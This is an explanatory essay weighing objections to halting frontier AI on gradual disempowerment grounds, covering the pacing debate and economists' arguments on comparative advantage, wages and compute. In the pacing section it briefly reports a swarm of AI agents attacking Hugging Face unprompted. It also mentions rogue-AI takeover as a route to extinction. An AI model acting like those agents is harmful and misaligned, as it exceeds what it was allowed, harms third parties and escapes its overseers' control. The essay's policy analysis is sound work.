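# Objections to halting frontier AI on gradual disempowerment grounds

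## What is the case for a halt that the critics reject?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture as AI replaces people step by step, without any seizure of power. Six researchers introduced the term in January 2025. One of them and several other writers have since concluded that governments should halt frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a halt means a long or indefinite enforced stop to developing models more capable than today's.

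Critics can dispute this argument's thesis by denying that people would lose influence in the way described, or that the loss would be so bad. They can also accept the thesis but still think a halt is a poor response to it. Objections of this second kind, however strong, don't refute the thesis.

### The thesis

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse, such as an AI-designed bioweapon, or an AI system that deceives its makers and grabs power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that requires neither. They published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

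The argument consists of six claims. The first is that economies, governments and other large social systems now broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues call any system, social or technical, "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, whereas AI researchers usually use the word only for AI systems.

Their second claim is that this alignment has two sources. One is explicit control, which people exercise deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools. Even a dictator has to staff the police with people, who may refuse an order. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent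 of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so the economy depends mostly on people's work and produces mostly for their consumption. Culture has had a similar check, since a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment does more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

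The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that if social systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both sources of alignment weaken. Even explicit control weakens, because a strike by replaceable workers achieves little and a consumer without wages has little to spend. The fourth claim is that existing systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The fifth is that the systems are connected, so companies can use money to gain political influence and use that influence to make more money. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. For example, if the state supports everybody out of taxes on AI profits, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The sixth is that if enough of this drift happens at once, people end up disempowered, unable to meaningfully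 command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues would call that an existential catastrophe, and they think it could plausibly end in extinction.

The argument is that competition would push people to replace workers with AI even when they would rather not. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a manufacturer called Hammer Co., whose chief executive knows the workers and their families and does not want to dismiss them. Then a competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and for less money. Customers want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. must replace its staff or close. Nobody in the story wanted this result, even though the machines worked as intended. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to feel the same pressure from rival states, in war and administration as much as in trade. They therefore argue that aligning each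 AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system might do exactly what its owner asked while society as a whole moved away from what people want.

Disempowerment could be relative or, worse, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer but lose their share of influence over what happens. The labour share (the fraction of national income paid for human work) falls towards zero, and people live on capital income, redistribution or a basic income. Economic growth looks excellent, but more and more of it consists of AI systems building things for AI systems. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them on laws, draft them and interpret them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and a government with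 an automated security force has no reason to fear a revolt.

Absolute disempowerment would be a disaster by anybody's standards, but relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues grant that it might never push the quality of life below current levels. They consider it bad because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. A reader who does not much mind who is in control, so long as everyone is comfortable, will want to know why relative disempowerment would lead to the absolute kind. Kulveit and colleagues propose mechanisms by which this could happen, but do not estimate how likely it is.

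They also warn against being reassured by good economic times. In a simplified model in the paper, which draws on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, a decade of rising pay would be compatible with the thesis, which makes the thesis harder to dismiss or to check.

### What the paper proposes

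Kulveit and colleagues start their list of remedies with measurement. They want to measure AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They would also track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it.

The next proposals would limit AI influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what assets AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue progressively to pay for redistribution and for keeping people involved in key sectors. To strengthen people's position directly, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, along with AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Finally, they propose research into what they call "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep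 a whole civilisation of people and AI systems answerable to people. They admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what this would look like.

The list does not include a halt. In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues hope to moderate the growth of AI influence while keeping the benefits of AI. They expect the limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps", for two reasons. First, a limit on AI gives up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by evading it. Second, if only some countries adopt the limits, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least say. The paper gives readers grounds for alarm, but both reasons for doubting limits also seem to apply to a halt, which is the most drastic limit and would give up a lot of value.

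### From the thesis to a halt

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the paper's six authors, does call for a halt. Answering a survey in January 2026 on how societies might become resilient in the age of AI, Krueger (2026) wrote that the main thing to do was to implement an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He judged that unless the world changes course, human extinction is more likely than not, either quickly through a "rogue AI" event or more slowly through gradual disempowerment. He added that other mitigations might lower the risk, but not to an acceptable level. Those mitigations presumably include the ones proposed in the paper he co-wrote, so his position goes further than the paper's.

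Krueger now runs Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to help society confront the risks of AI. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities, with the United States and China doing most of the enforcing, and thinks the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. In his short survey answer, Krueger leaves open whether gradual disempowerment would justify a ban on its own.

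The forum post *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues for a global moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field). It lists problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their makers intended, including gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment and AI-enabled coups. Solving one of these would leave the others, whereas a moratorium would buy time to work on them all. The author is not certain that campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort, and concedes that a pause would be difficult to achieve, but expects it to be easier than solving every problem on the list in a short time. The author also complains that research agendas on these problems rarely mention a pause, even to reject it, and this complaint applies to the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

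One reader of the post objected that a superintelligence faithful to somebody's values would deal with disempowerment however that person wished, leaving only a political struggle over whose values to use. The author replied that power-hungry people win such struggles. The discussion had quickly shifted from a slow drift into disempowerment to a contest for control of one very powerful system, which is a different problem from the one Hammer Co. faces.

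Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches a similar conclusion from a related worry about a handoff, which is a deliberate transfer of important decisions from people to AI systems. He believes the AI companies know that a handoff is unwanted and have no better plan. He knows of only one less doomed alternative, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Unlike a handoff, gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to choose it, but in both cases people stop making the important decisions.

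Many supporters of a ban have reasons other than gradual disempowerment. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before another "warning shot". Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Someone who fears a rogue system can accept every objection to the disempowerment argument and still consistently support a halt.

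### Halt and pacing

Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up, without stopping it. The idea is now prominent because of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or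 technical progress".

Amodei (2026) went further in a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He sketched legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems improving AI systems, but rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely.

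The two policies differ in what would end the slowdown, and for the disempowerment thesis this matters more than how long each lasts. Under pacing, development continues once a model is demonstrably safe. But the robots at Hammer Co. are safe. They do what their owner bought them to do, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, this is how the problem begins. Pacing could therefore achieve its own goal without addressing disempowerment, except by gaining time for public debate, a benefit Amodei mentions.

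A mandatory delay might not gain much time. In his second essay, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a markedly more capable model may help to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tested this proposal with a forecasting model that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project maintain. Assuming, generously, that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it delayed the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and the figure depends on the group's own view of how AI will develop, but a few months is little time to rebuild a tax system or a parliament.

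Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a working paper of October 2026 in which more than two dozen researchers propose halting the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Chip makers would switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. The researchers think this plan is enforceable because frontier training needs enormous facilities and a few firms dominate much of the chip supply chain. This partly answers the worry Kulveit and colleagues raise about evasion of limits on AI influence, since enforcing a rule about chips in a few factories is easier than limiting how much firms delegate to software in every office. It does less to address the worry that some countries would refuse to join.

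By early December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies mostly supported pacing. The Indian Express reported in September that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all welcomed Amodei's first essay. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Amodei and Altman had not signed. Support for a halt comes largely from campaigners, some researchers and a few members of Congress. According to Common Dreams, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for much the same in November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

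Lifland's position is between the camps. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for an international agreement. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed. Nautilus described the two governments that matter most as refusing to slow AI through regulation, and at that time they had accepted neither policy.

### Five premises

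Put together from these sources, the argument for a halt on disempowerment grounds runs as follows.

1. AI will displace people from most of the roles they now fill.
2. People's influence depends on their being needed.
3. The resulting loss of influence would be a catastrophe.
4. The loss could not be reversed in time.
5. A halt would prevent it at acceptable cost.

Kulveit and colleagues defend versions of premises 1 to 4, usually with a "could" or a "might". Krueger and the other advocates of a halt have to add premise 5. The conclusion needs all five, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance. That might still be enough to act on when extinction is among the possible outcomes.

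Premise 5 also depends on unstated assumptions. A halt as defined here freezes models' capabilities but doesn't restrict their adoption; under the inference-only proposal, companies would keep using the models they already have. If those models could displace people from most roles once every firm had learned to use them, a halt would come too late. A ten-year halt would also only postpone the problem unless people used the time to work on something like the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues list.

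Someone who fully accepts the thesis can still object that a halt would sacrifice too much, for instance in medicine and growth, because that objection applies only to premise 5. The objection that slow harms can be corrected as they appear applies to premise 4. It counts against both the thesis and the halt, because Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss would be effectively irreversible, and if it is not, governments can wait and see. They expect correction to fail because the companies and states that gain from displacement would also gain the means to resist correction.

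Critics who see status-quo bias in the argument, meaning a preference for an existing state because it exists and not because it is better, dispute premise 3. They ask why today's distribution of influence should be the standard. Those who expect property and votes to preserve human control deny premise 2, since an owner or a voter may keep power without working. Others object that nobody can test the argument, and question what grounds anyone has for believing the first four premises. They can cite the remark by Kulveit and colleagues that nobody has ever seen implicit alignment fail.

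Premise 1 faces two objections. The first is that AI mostly augments people, making them more productive or capable at tasks they keep, and so gives them more power than it takes away. The second, from trade theory, is that people would still have work even if machines became better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. The producer who gives up the least of other goods to make a given good has a reason to make it, even if that producer is worse at making everything.

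## Would comparative advantage keep people economically relevant?

Some economists accept that machines may one day do every job better than any person, but reject premise 1, the claim that AI will displace people from most of the roles they now fill. They rely on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why a country that is worse at every industry still has something to export. If the same holds between people and machines, people will always have work to do. This objection counts against a halt only to the extent that it defeats the thesis of gradual disempowerment.

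### A worked example

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or give 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or give half a lesson. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only 2. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in teaching.

If the person switches from writing to teaching for an hour, the economy loses one report. But the person teaches half a lesson that the AI would otherwise have taught, which frees a fortieth of an hour of the AI's time, enough to write 2.5 reports. The economy ends up with the same number of lessons and 1.5 more reports. A gain like this exists whenever the person and the AI would give up different numbers of reports to teach a lesson, no matter how much faster the AI is at both tasks.

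If the AI still gives some of the lessons, competition sets the price of a lesson at a twentieth of the price of an hour of compute (the computing power that runs the AI). The person gives half a lesson in an hour, so their hourly pay is a fortieth, or 2.5 per cent, of the price of an hour of compute.

| Price of an hour of compute | Price of a report | Price of a lesson | Person's pay for an hour of teaching |
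|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $4 | $20 | $10 |
| $1 | 1 cent | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

The theorem holds in both rows. It guarantees gains from trade, but not a living wage. Pay can also fall below 2.5 per cent. If so many people teach that the AI stops giving lessons, the price of a lesson can fall as low as two reports, and at that price the person's pay is 1 per cent.

Somebody who wants only reports and lessons is equally well off in both rows, because an hour's pay buys half a lesson or 2.5 reports in each. Without the AI, an hour's work produced only one report. But people are worse off in the second row if they also need things that AI does not make cheaper. If a meal costs $5 because it takes land and energy to produce, an hour of teaching buys two meals in the first row, while in the second a single meal takes 200 hours of teaching. How well people can live on their wages therefore depends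 on how scarce compute stays compared with the other things they need, and most of the disagreement among economists is about this.

### Smith's argument from scarce compute

The economist Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a newsletter post that set off a long argument. He accepts that AI may come to do every task better than people, but still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still pays the secretary to type, because the venture capitalist's time is worth more spent on deals.

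The secretary has a job because the investor's time is limited. Smith argues that compute limits AI in the same way, since there will always be a finite amount of it and human brains and muscles use none. Suppose a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce $200. Using the compute as the doctor gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human sees the patient. When readers replied that compute would become almost free, Smith answered that a society with more AI is richer and therefore demands more compute. Buyers with the most valuable uses bid up its price, so using it for the least valuable ones is still wasteful.

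The example works because the $2,000 doesn't change, so Smith's argument requires demand for compute to keep pace with supply. If compute kept growing, firms would do the most valuable engineering first and then turn to less valuable projects, until an hour of AI engineering was worth no more than an hour of AI doctoring. At that point patients could hire the AI, and a human doctor who produced a fifth as much could charge only a fifth as much. Whether that would still be a good income depends on the price of compute, as in the table.

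Smith reposted the essay in 2026 to clarify that he had claimed only that plentiful jobs are possible if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't save them once the urban land and human effort used to keep them earned more elsewhere. Similarly, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith expects governments to step in before that happens. He also points out that the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, may limit compute without legislation. But he now describes the post as a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Sanders wants.

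Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists. AI interprets the scans while the radiologist talks to the patient and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment, since the compute an AI would need for that conversation could instead diagnose thousands of scans. This is plausible for hospitals in the near future, but it supports the general claim less well, because part of its appeal comes from assuming that a machine could not do the radiologist's share of the job.

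### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett replied to all arguments of this kind in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Barnett accepts that people would keep a comparative advantage in something, but he says this is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food, because anyone can find a job if they are willing to work for nothing.

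His own argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land or any other input in fixed supply, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AGI can do everything a worker can, running more copies of it amounts to adding workers.

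With illustrative exponents of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the wage falls to about a quarter of its original level if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Technology would have to become about four times as productive to keep the wage from falling. Barnett thinks it may do better than that for many years, because AGI would also speed up research. He doubts it can do so forever, since growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the constraint and wages fall.

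Before the Industrial Revolution, similar pressure on wages kept most people poor, but wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers died and the survivors earned more. If AGI can replace workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AGI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. One reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post defending the optimistic view, argued that people would have a comparative advantage only in theory, because it would be more profitable to use their food and land to run more AI.

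Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal estimates that don't come from his formula. The argument about physical limits gives little support to the 20-year figure, because he believes technology is still far from those limits. That figure must rest mainly on his other mechanism, in which copies of AGI multiply faster than anyone can build the railways and factories for them to work with. But he is fairly hopeful that technological progress would outweigh this effect for a while. His reply shows that comparative advantage cannot rule out starvation wages, but it gives much less reason to think they are likely in the next few decades.

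### Two models of full automation

The warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* that wages could rise for years and then collapse draws on simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024) of how wages would change as machines take over one task after another. Their paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treats all work as a set of small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Wages stay high as long as workers are scarce for the tasks only people can do. But even before machines can do everything, automation can shrink those tasks so quickly that there are too many people for them. Some people then have to compete directly with machines, and wages drop to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

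The long-run result depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. The brain's finite computing power suggests that it does. In that case machines reach the limit and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, and enough of the work lies at the difficult end, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. In both simulations wages collapsed, while the economy grew roughly ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario. In another simulation, a sudden burst of automation made wages collapse, but a long tail of hard tasks remained and wages recovered once enough capital had accumulated, so a slump in wages would not prove that people had become permanently unnecessary.

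Smith recommends this paper as a formal treatment of some of his ideas and notes that wages in it never fall to zero. But it isn't a very good test of comparative advantage, because in its basic version a person and a unit of capital are equally productive at every task machines can do. Neither gives up less than the other by doing one of these tasks instead of another, so neither has a comparative advantage in any of them.

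In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo presents a model in which the costs do differ. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replicate every kind of valuable work, and that the supply of compute grows without bound. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't.

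Restrepo explains why his main result, that machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. If AI specialised in half of the bottleneck work and people in the other half, the AI half would grow with the supply of compute while the human half stood still, and the economy could not keep growing until some compute moved to the human half. Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A much larger country makes both goods and sets their prices. The AI does the same in the worked example when it gives lessons as well as writing reports.

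Restrepo then finds that a person's wage tends towards A × C, where C is the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work the person can do and A is the output per unit of compute. In the worked example, C is a fortieth of an AI-hour. Total output grows with compute while the human contribution stays roughly fixed, so labour's share of output tends to zero. People who do supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than A × C, because otherwise automating that work would be profitable.

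Restrepo is still optimistic about pay. He proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. A group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to stay. The proof fails if the zone also needs land and energy that the AI economy would compete for. That is the case that worries Barnett, although Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. The two economists therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that compute will determine wages, but they differ on whether it will also make land and energy expensive.

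Restrepo's model gives mixed support to Smith's claim that the value of AI's time rises without limit. When the supply of compute limits automation, the value of each unit of compute falls as compute accumulates, then levels off above zero. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, the equations imply that wages keep rising with technology, but output rises faster and the labour share still vanishes. People could therefore get richer every year while mattering less to the economy, which is relative disempowerment.

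Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. Computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace computers would match human brains in total capacity in roughly 25 to 40 years. This estimate is crude, because an AI system may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

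In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give reasons to expect both slower and faster change. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–18. They also cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks that machines can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But better algorithms substitute for chips, and improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute for training language models. They are also much less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain, because his comparison starts from a world with no automation, whereas ours is already partly automated, and because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most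 expert part of a job.

Fortune (2026) presented the paper's most optimistic idea more strongly than the paper does, reporting that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In the paper, he calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and he adds that such work would not bring rising wages.

### Work that people want people to do

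In these models, a lesson from a person and a lesson from an AI are the same product, but some customers see them as different. Parents who will pay $20 for a lesson from a person when an AI's lesson costs five cents are buying something the AI cannot supply, so the price of compute no longer limits what the teacher earns. This argument is therefore separate from comparative advantage.

Sport is the clearest example of work that may stay human. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, since spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, opens by considering whether a wider "relational sector" might stay scarce because customers there value having a human provider. Korinek and Suh similarly allow for "nostalgic jobs",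 such as priest or judge, which a society keeps for people even though machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is very strong. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anybody would still insist on a human. He asks the same about a sick child whom an AI could diagnose better. People would probably accept the AI for the child's diagnosis but still want humans to play in a football match, and a great deal of work falls between those two cases.

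Buyers must also be able to tell human work from machine work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that scarcity sustains good wages, and that cheap AI output removes that scarcity even in occupations where the number of jobs holds up. The pressure on wages is weaker where customers will pay for human origin, where mistakes have serious consequences or where the law requires a responsible person. As its title suggests, the paper treats proof of human origin as infrastructure that a labour market would need. Without such proof, a seller could pass off machine work as human and undercut people who do the work themselves.

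Demand for human-made goods is also limited because it comes from people. A firm run by AI systems has no reason to pay extra for a human accountant. If people's share of total spending shrinks, the market for human-made goods also shrinks as a share of the economy, even if it grows in absolute terms. That market could still support people comfortably, though they would mostly be selling to each other.

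### The trouble of employing people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the theory of comparative advantage but denies that it would keep people in work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he granted that there would always be some wage at which hiring a person is profitable in principle, but said that hiring people takes effort and that they make mistakes. He points out that nobody employs 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even though they could do something useful. Employing them is illegal, and he expects people in general to end up in a similar position. Trusting them with anything important would seem irresponsible, and a hospital that let a human perform surgery would look as if it had let a child do it.

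In the worked example, an hour of human teaching saves the AI 90 seconds. If briefing the teacher, checking the lesson and correcting mistakes takes more than 90 seconds of the AI's time, the trade loses money, whether compute costs $400 an hour or $1. If the AI became ten times faster at teaching, the hour would save it only nine seconds. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, added that firms would by then have rebuilt their offices and factories around machines, so a person in the process would slow everything down. He agrees with economists that mass unemployment may take a long time to arrive, but thinks comparative advantage would only delay it.

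The argument has a gap, because people do not need an AI to hire them. They can teach each other and cut each other's hair without coordinating with machines, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI. Duvenaud's point is more relevant to whether people would keep a place in the main economy, where the important decisions are made, than to whether they could make a living outside it. To make that living, they would need land and energy. In the interview highlights that Wiblin published, Duvenaud expects a period that feels good for most people, with cheap goods and better services. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that it needs the same land or power as people do.

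For now, concerns about reliability often favour people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes that unchecked AI work can create legal liability, so people keep some value as verifiers of last resort. People also have an advantage in judging situations so new that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, but the paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional". More generally, it describes human comparative advantage as retreating into two shrinking domains, physical work and work whose results are hard to measure. If AI systems become more reliable than the people checking them, liability will become a reason to favour AI over people, as Duvenaud argues.

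Barnett and Duvenaud both assume AI that can do everything a person can, for less money. Duvenaud has complained that most economists won't consider this case and only model machines that are still good complements to human labour. The complaint doesn't apply to Restrepo or to Korinek and Suh, who do model this case and whose results support much of his argument. Near-term forecasts look quite different. Even in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, the economy still needs workers, who move out of cognitive occupations into others. The change would be painful for many people, with cognitive wages ending up 11.5 per cent below where they would have been without AI, though wages elsewhere grow faster.

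### Does a job bring influence?

Suppose the objection succeeds and almost everybody has decently paid work. Premise 2 of the argument for a halt says that people's influence depends on being needed. As Duvenaud put it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Workers are protected by the loss others would suffer if they stopped working, and having a job is weaker evidence of being needed in this sense than it looks.

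In the worked example, if a thousand teachers strike for an hour, their lessons can be covered with 25 hours of AI time. Their employers lose almost exactly what they would have paid in wages, so they have hardly any reason to make concessions. Today, a general strike would stop nearly all output, including the large part that doesn't go to workers. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working now, but that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

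The kind of job people keep also matters. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work, which machines would take over, include decision making, national security and policing. Those are the roles that let people refuse an order or block a policy. His examples of work that might stay human include hospitality, live performance and customer support. A country could have full employment in such jobs even if its government had no practical need of its citizens.

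However, a small number of jobs can carry a lot of influence. Restrepo also lists judicial work as supplementary, and Korinek and Suh include the work of judges and lawmakers among the tasks a society might choose not to automate. If people kept those jobs and did more than sign what an AI had drafted, they would keep much of their control over the state, even if their pay were a tiny share of GDP. But they would have those jobs mainly because of a political decision, rather than comparative advantage.

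### Does the objection remove the case for a halt?

If people will always have work that others depend on, premise 1 fails and so does the disempowerment argument for a halt, though there may be other grounds for one. None of the economists above shows that people always will. Smith comes closest, but since his clarification his argument depends on a limit to the total amount of AI, which governments may have to impose. That policy would differ from a halt, because a cap on data centres restricts the amount of AI but lets each model become more capable. The plan for inference-only chips would do the reverse. Someone persuaded by Smith has a reason to prefer the cap, but would still have to explain how to keep countries from breaking it to get ahead of their rivals. Advocates of a halt face the same problem.

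People can reject the comparative advantage objection without supporting a halt. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but they still welcome it. They expect most people to be far better off, because wages are only one source of income. Their argument depends on people keeping their investments and other entitlements when nobody needs their labour.

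The models also give some support to slowing down. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation on the way to AGI could bring workers large gains, though it would mean giving up a growing fraction of output. In their model, a halt would fix the threshold below which machines can do the work. If plenty of tasks were still above that threshold, workers would stay scarce and further investment would raise their wages. But a halt after machines could do nearly everything would preserve an economy in which wages had already fallen.

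If compute stays scarce for another 20 or 30 years, people may keep good wages throughout that time without a halt. That would give governments more time than a ten-year halt to decide what should replace workers' leverage. But models could keep becoming more capable while compute stayed scarce, and wages would then stay high only because the models were expensive to run. If governments waited for wages to fall before halting development, models that could replace people would already exist.

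## Does AI give people more power than it takes away?

Many people who welcome AI say it gives ordinary people abilities that only the well-off used to have. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain an eviction notice, check it for mistakes and draft a reply. Someone who has never programmed can build an app, and a migrant can fill in official forms in a language they don't speak.

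The claim that AI gives people more power than it takes away supports two objections. The first is to the gradual disempowerment thesis. If AI mostly augments people, then premise 1 of the argument for a halt, that AI will displace people from most of their roles, is false. The second is to the halt itself, because stopping development would withhold power from the people who have the least.

### Three meanings of power

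Whether AI gives people more power than it takes away depends on what "power" means. It can mean capability (what a person can get done), relative power (how well a person does when their interests conflict with somebody else's), or collective power (people's joint ability to make courts, companies and governments serve them).

A chatbot that helps a tenant write a better letter to the landlord increases the tenant's capability. But if the landlord uses AI to send well-argued notices to 500 tenants, this tenant may be no more likely to keep the flat, and so may have gained no power relative to the landlord. Tenants' collective power depends on things like whether they can get a bad housing law changed, and a better letter does little to help with that.

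The gradual disempowerment thesis is about relative and collective power, which people could lose even as they became richer and more capable. Evidence that AI makes individuals more capable therefore counts against it only if that capability also gives them influence over other people and institutions.

### Tools, agents and delegates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but better tools have given them far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another such tool. They think it will spread over decades, because organisations change their habits and rules slowly, and that more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking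 AI systems. In their view, businesses have good reason to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is more interested in what people could do together. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he imagines AI agents that negotiate for their owners based on the owners' preferences. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that people could settle many disputes through private deals if bargaining cost nothing.

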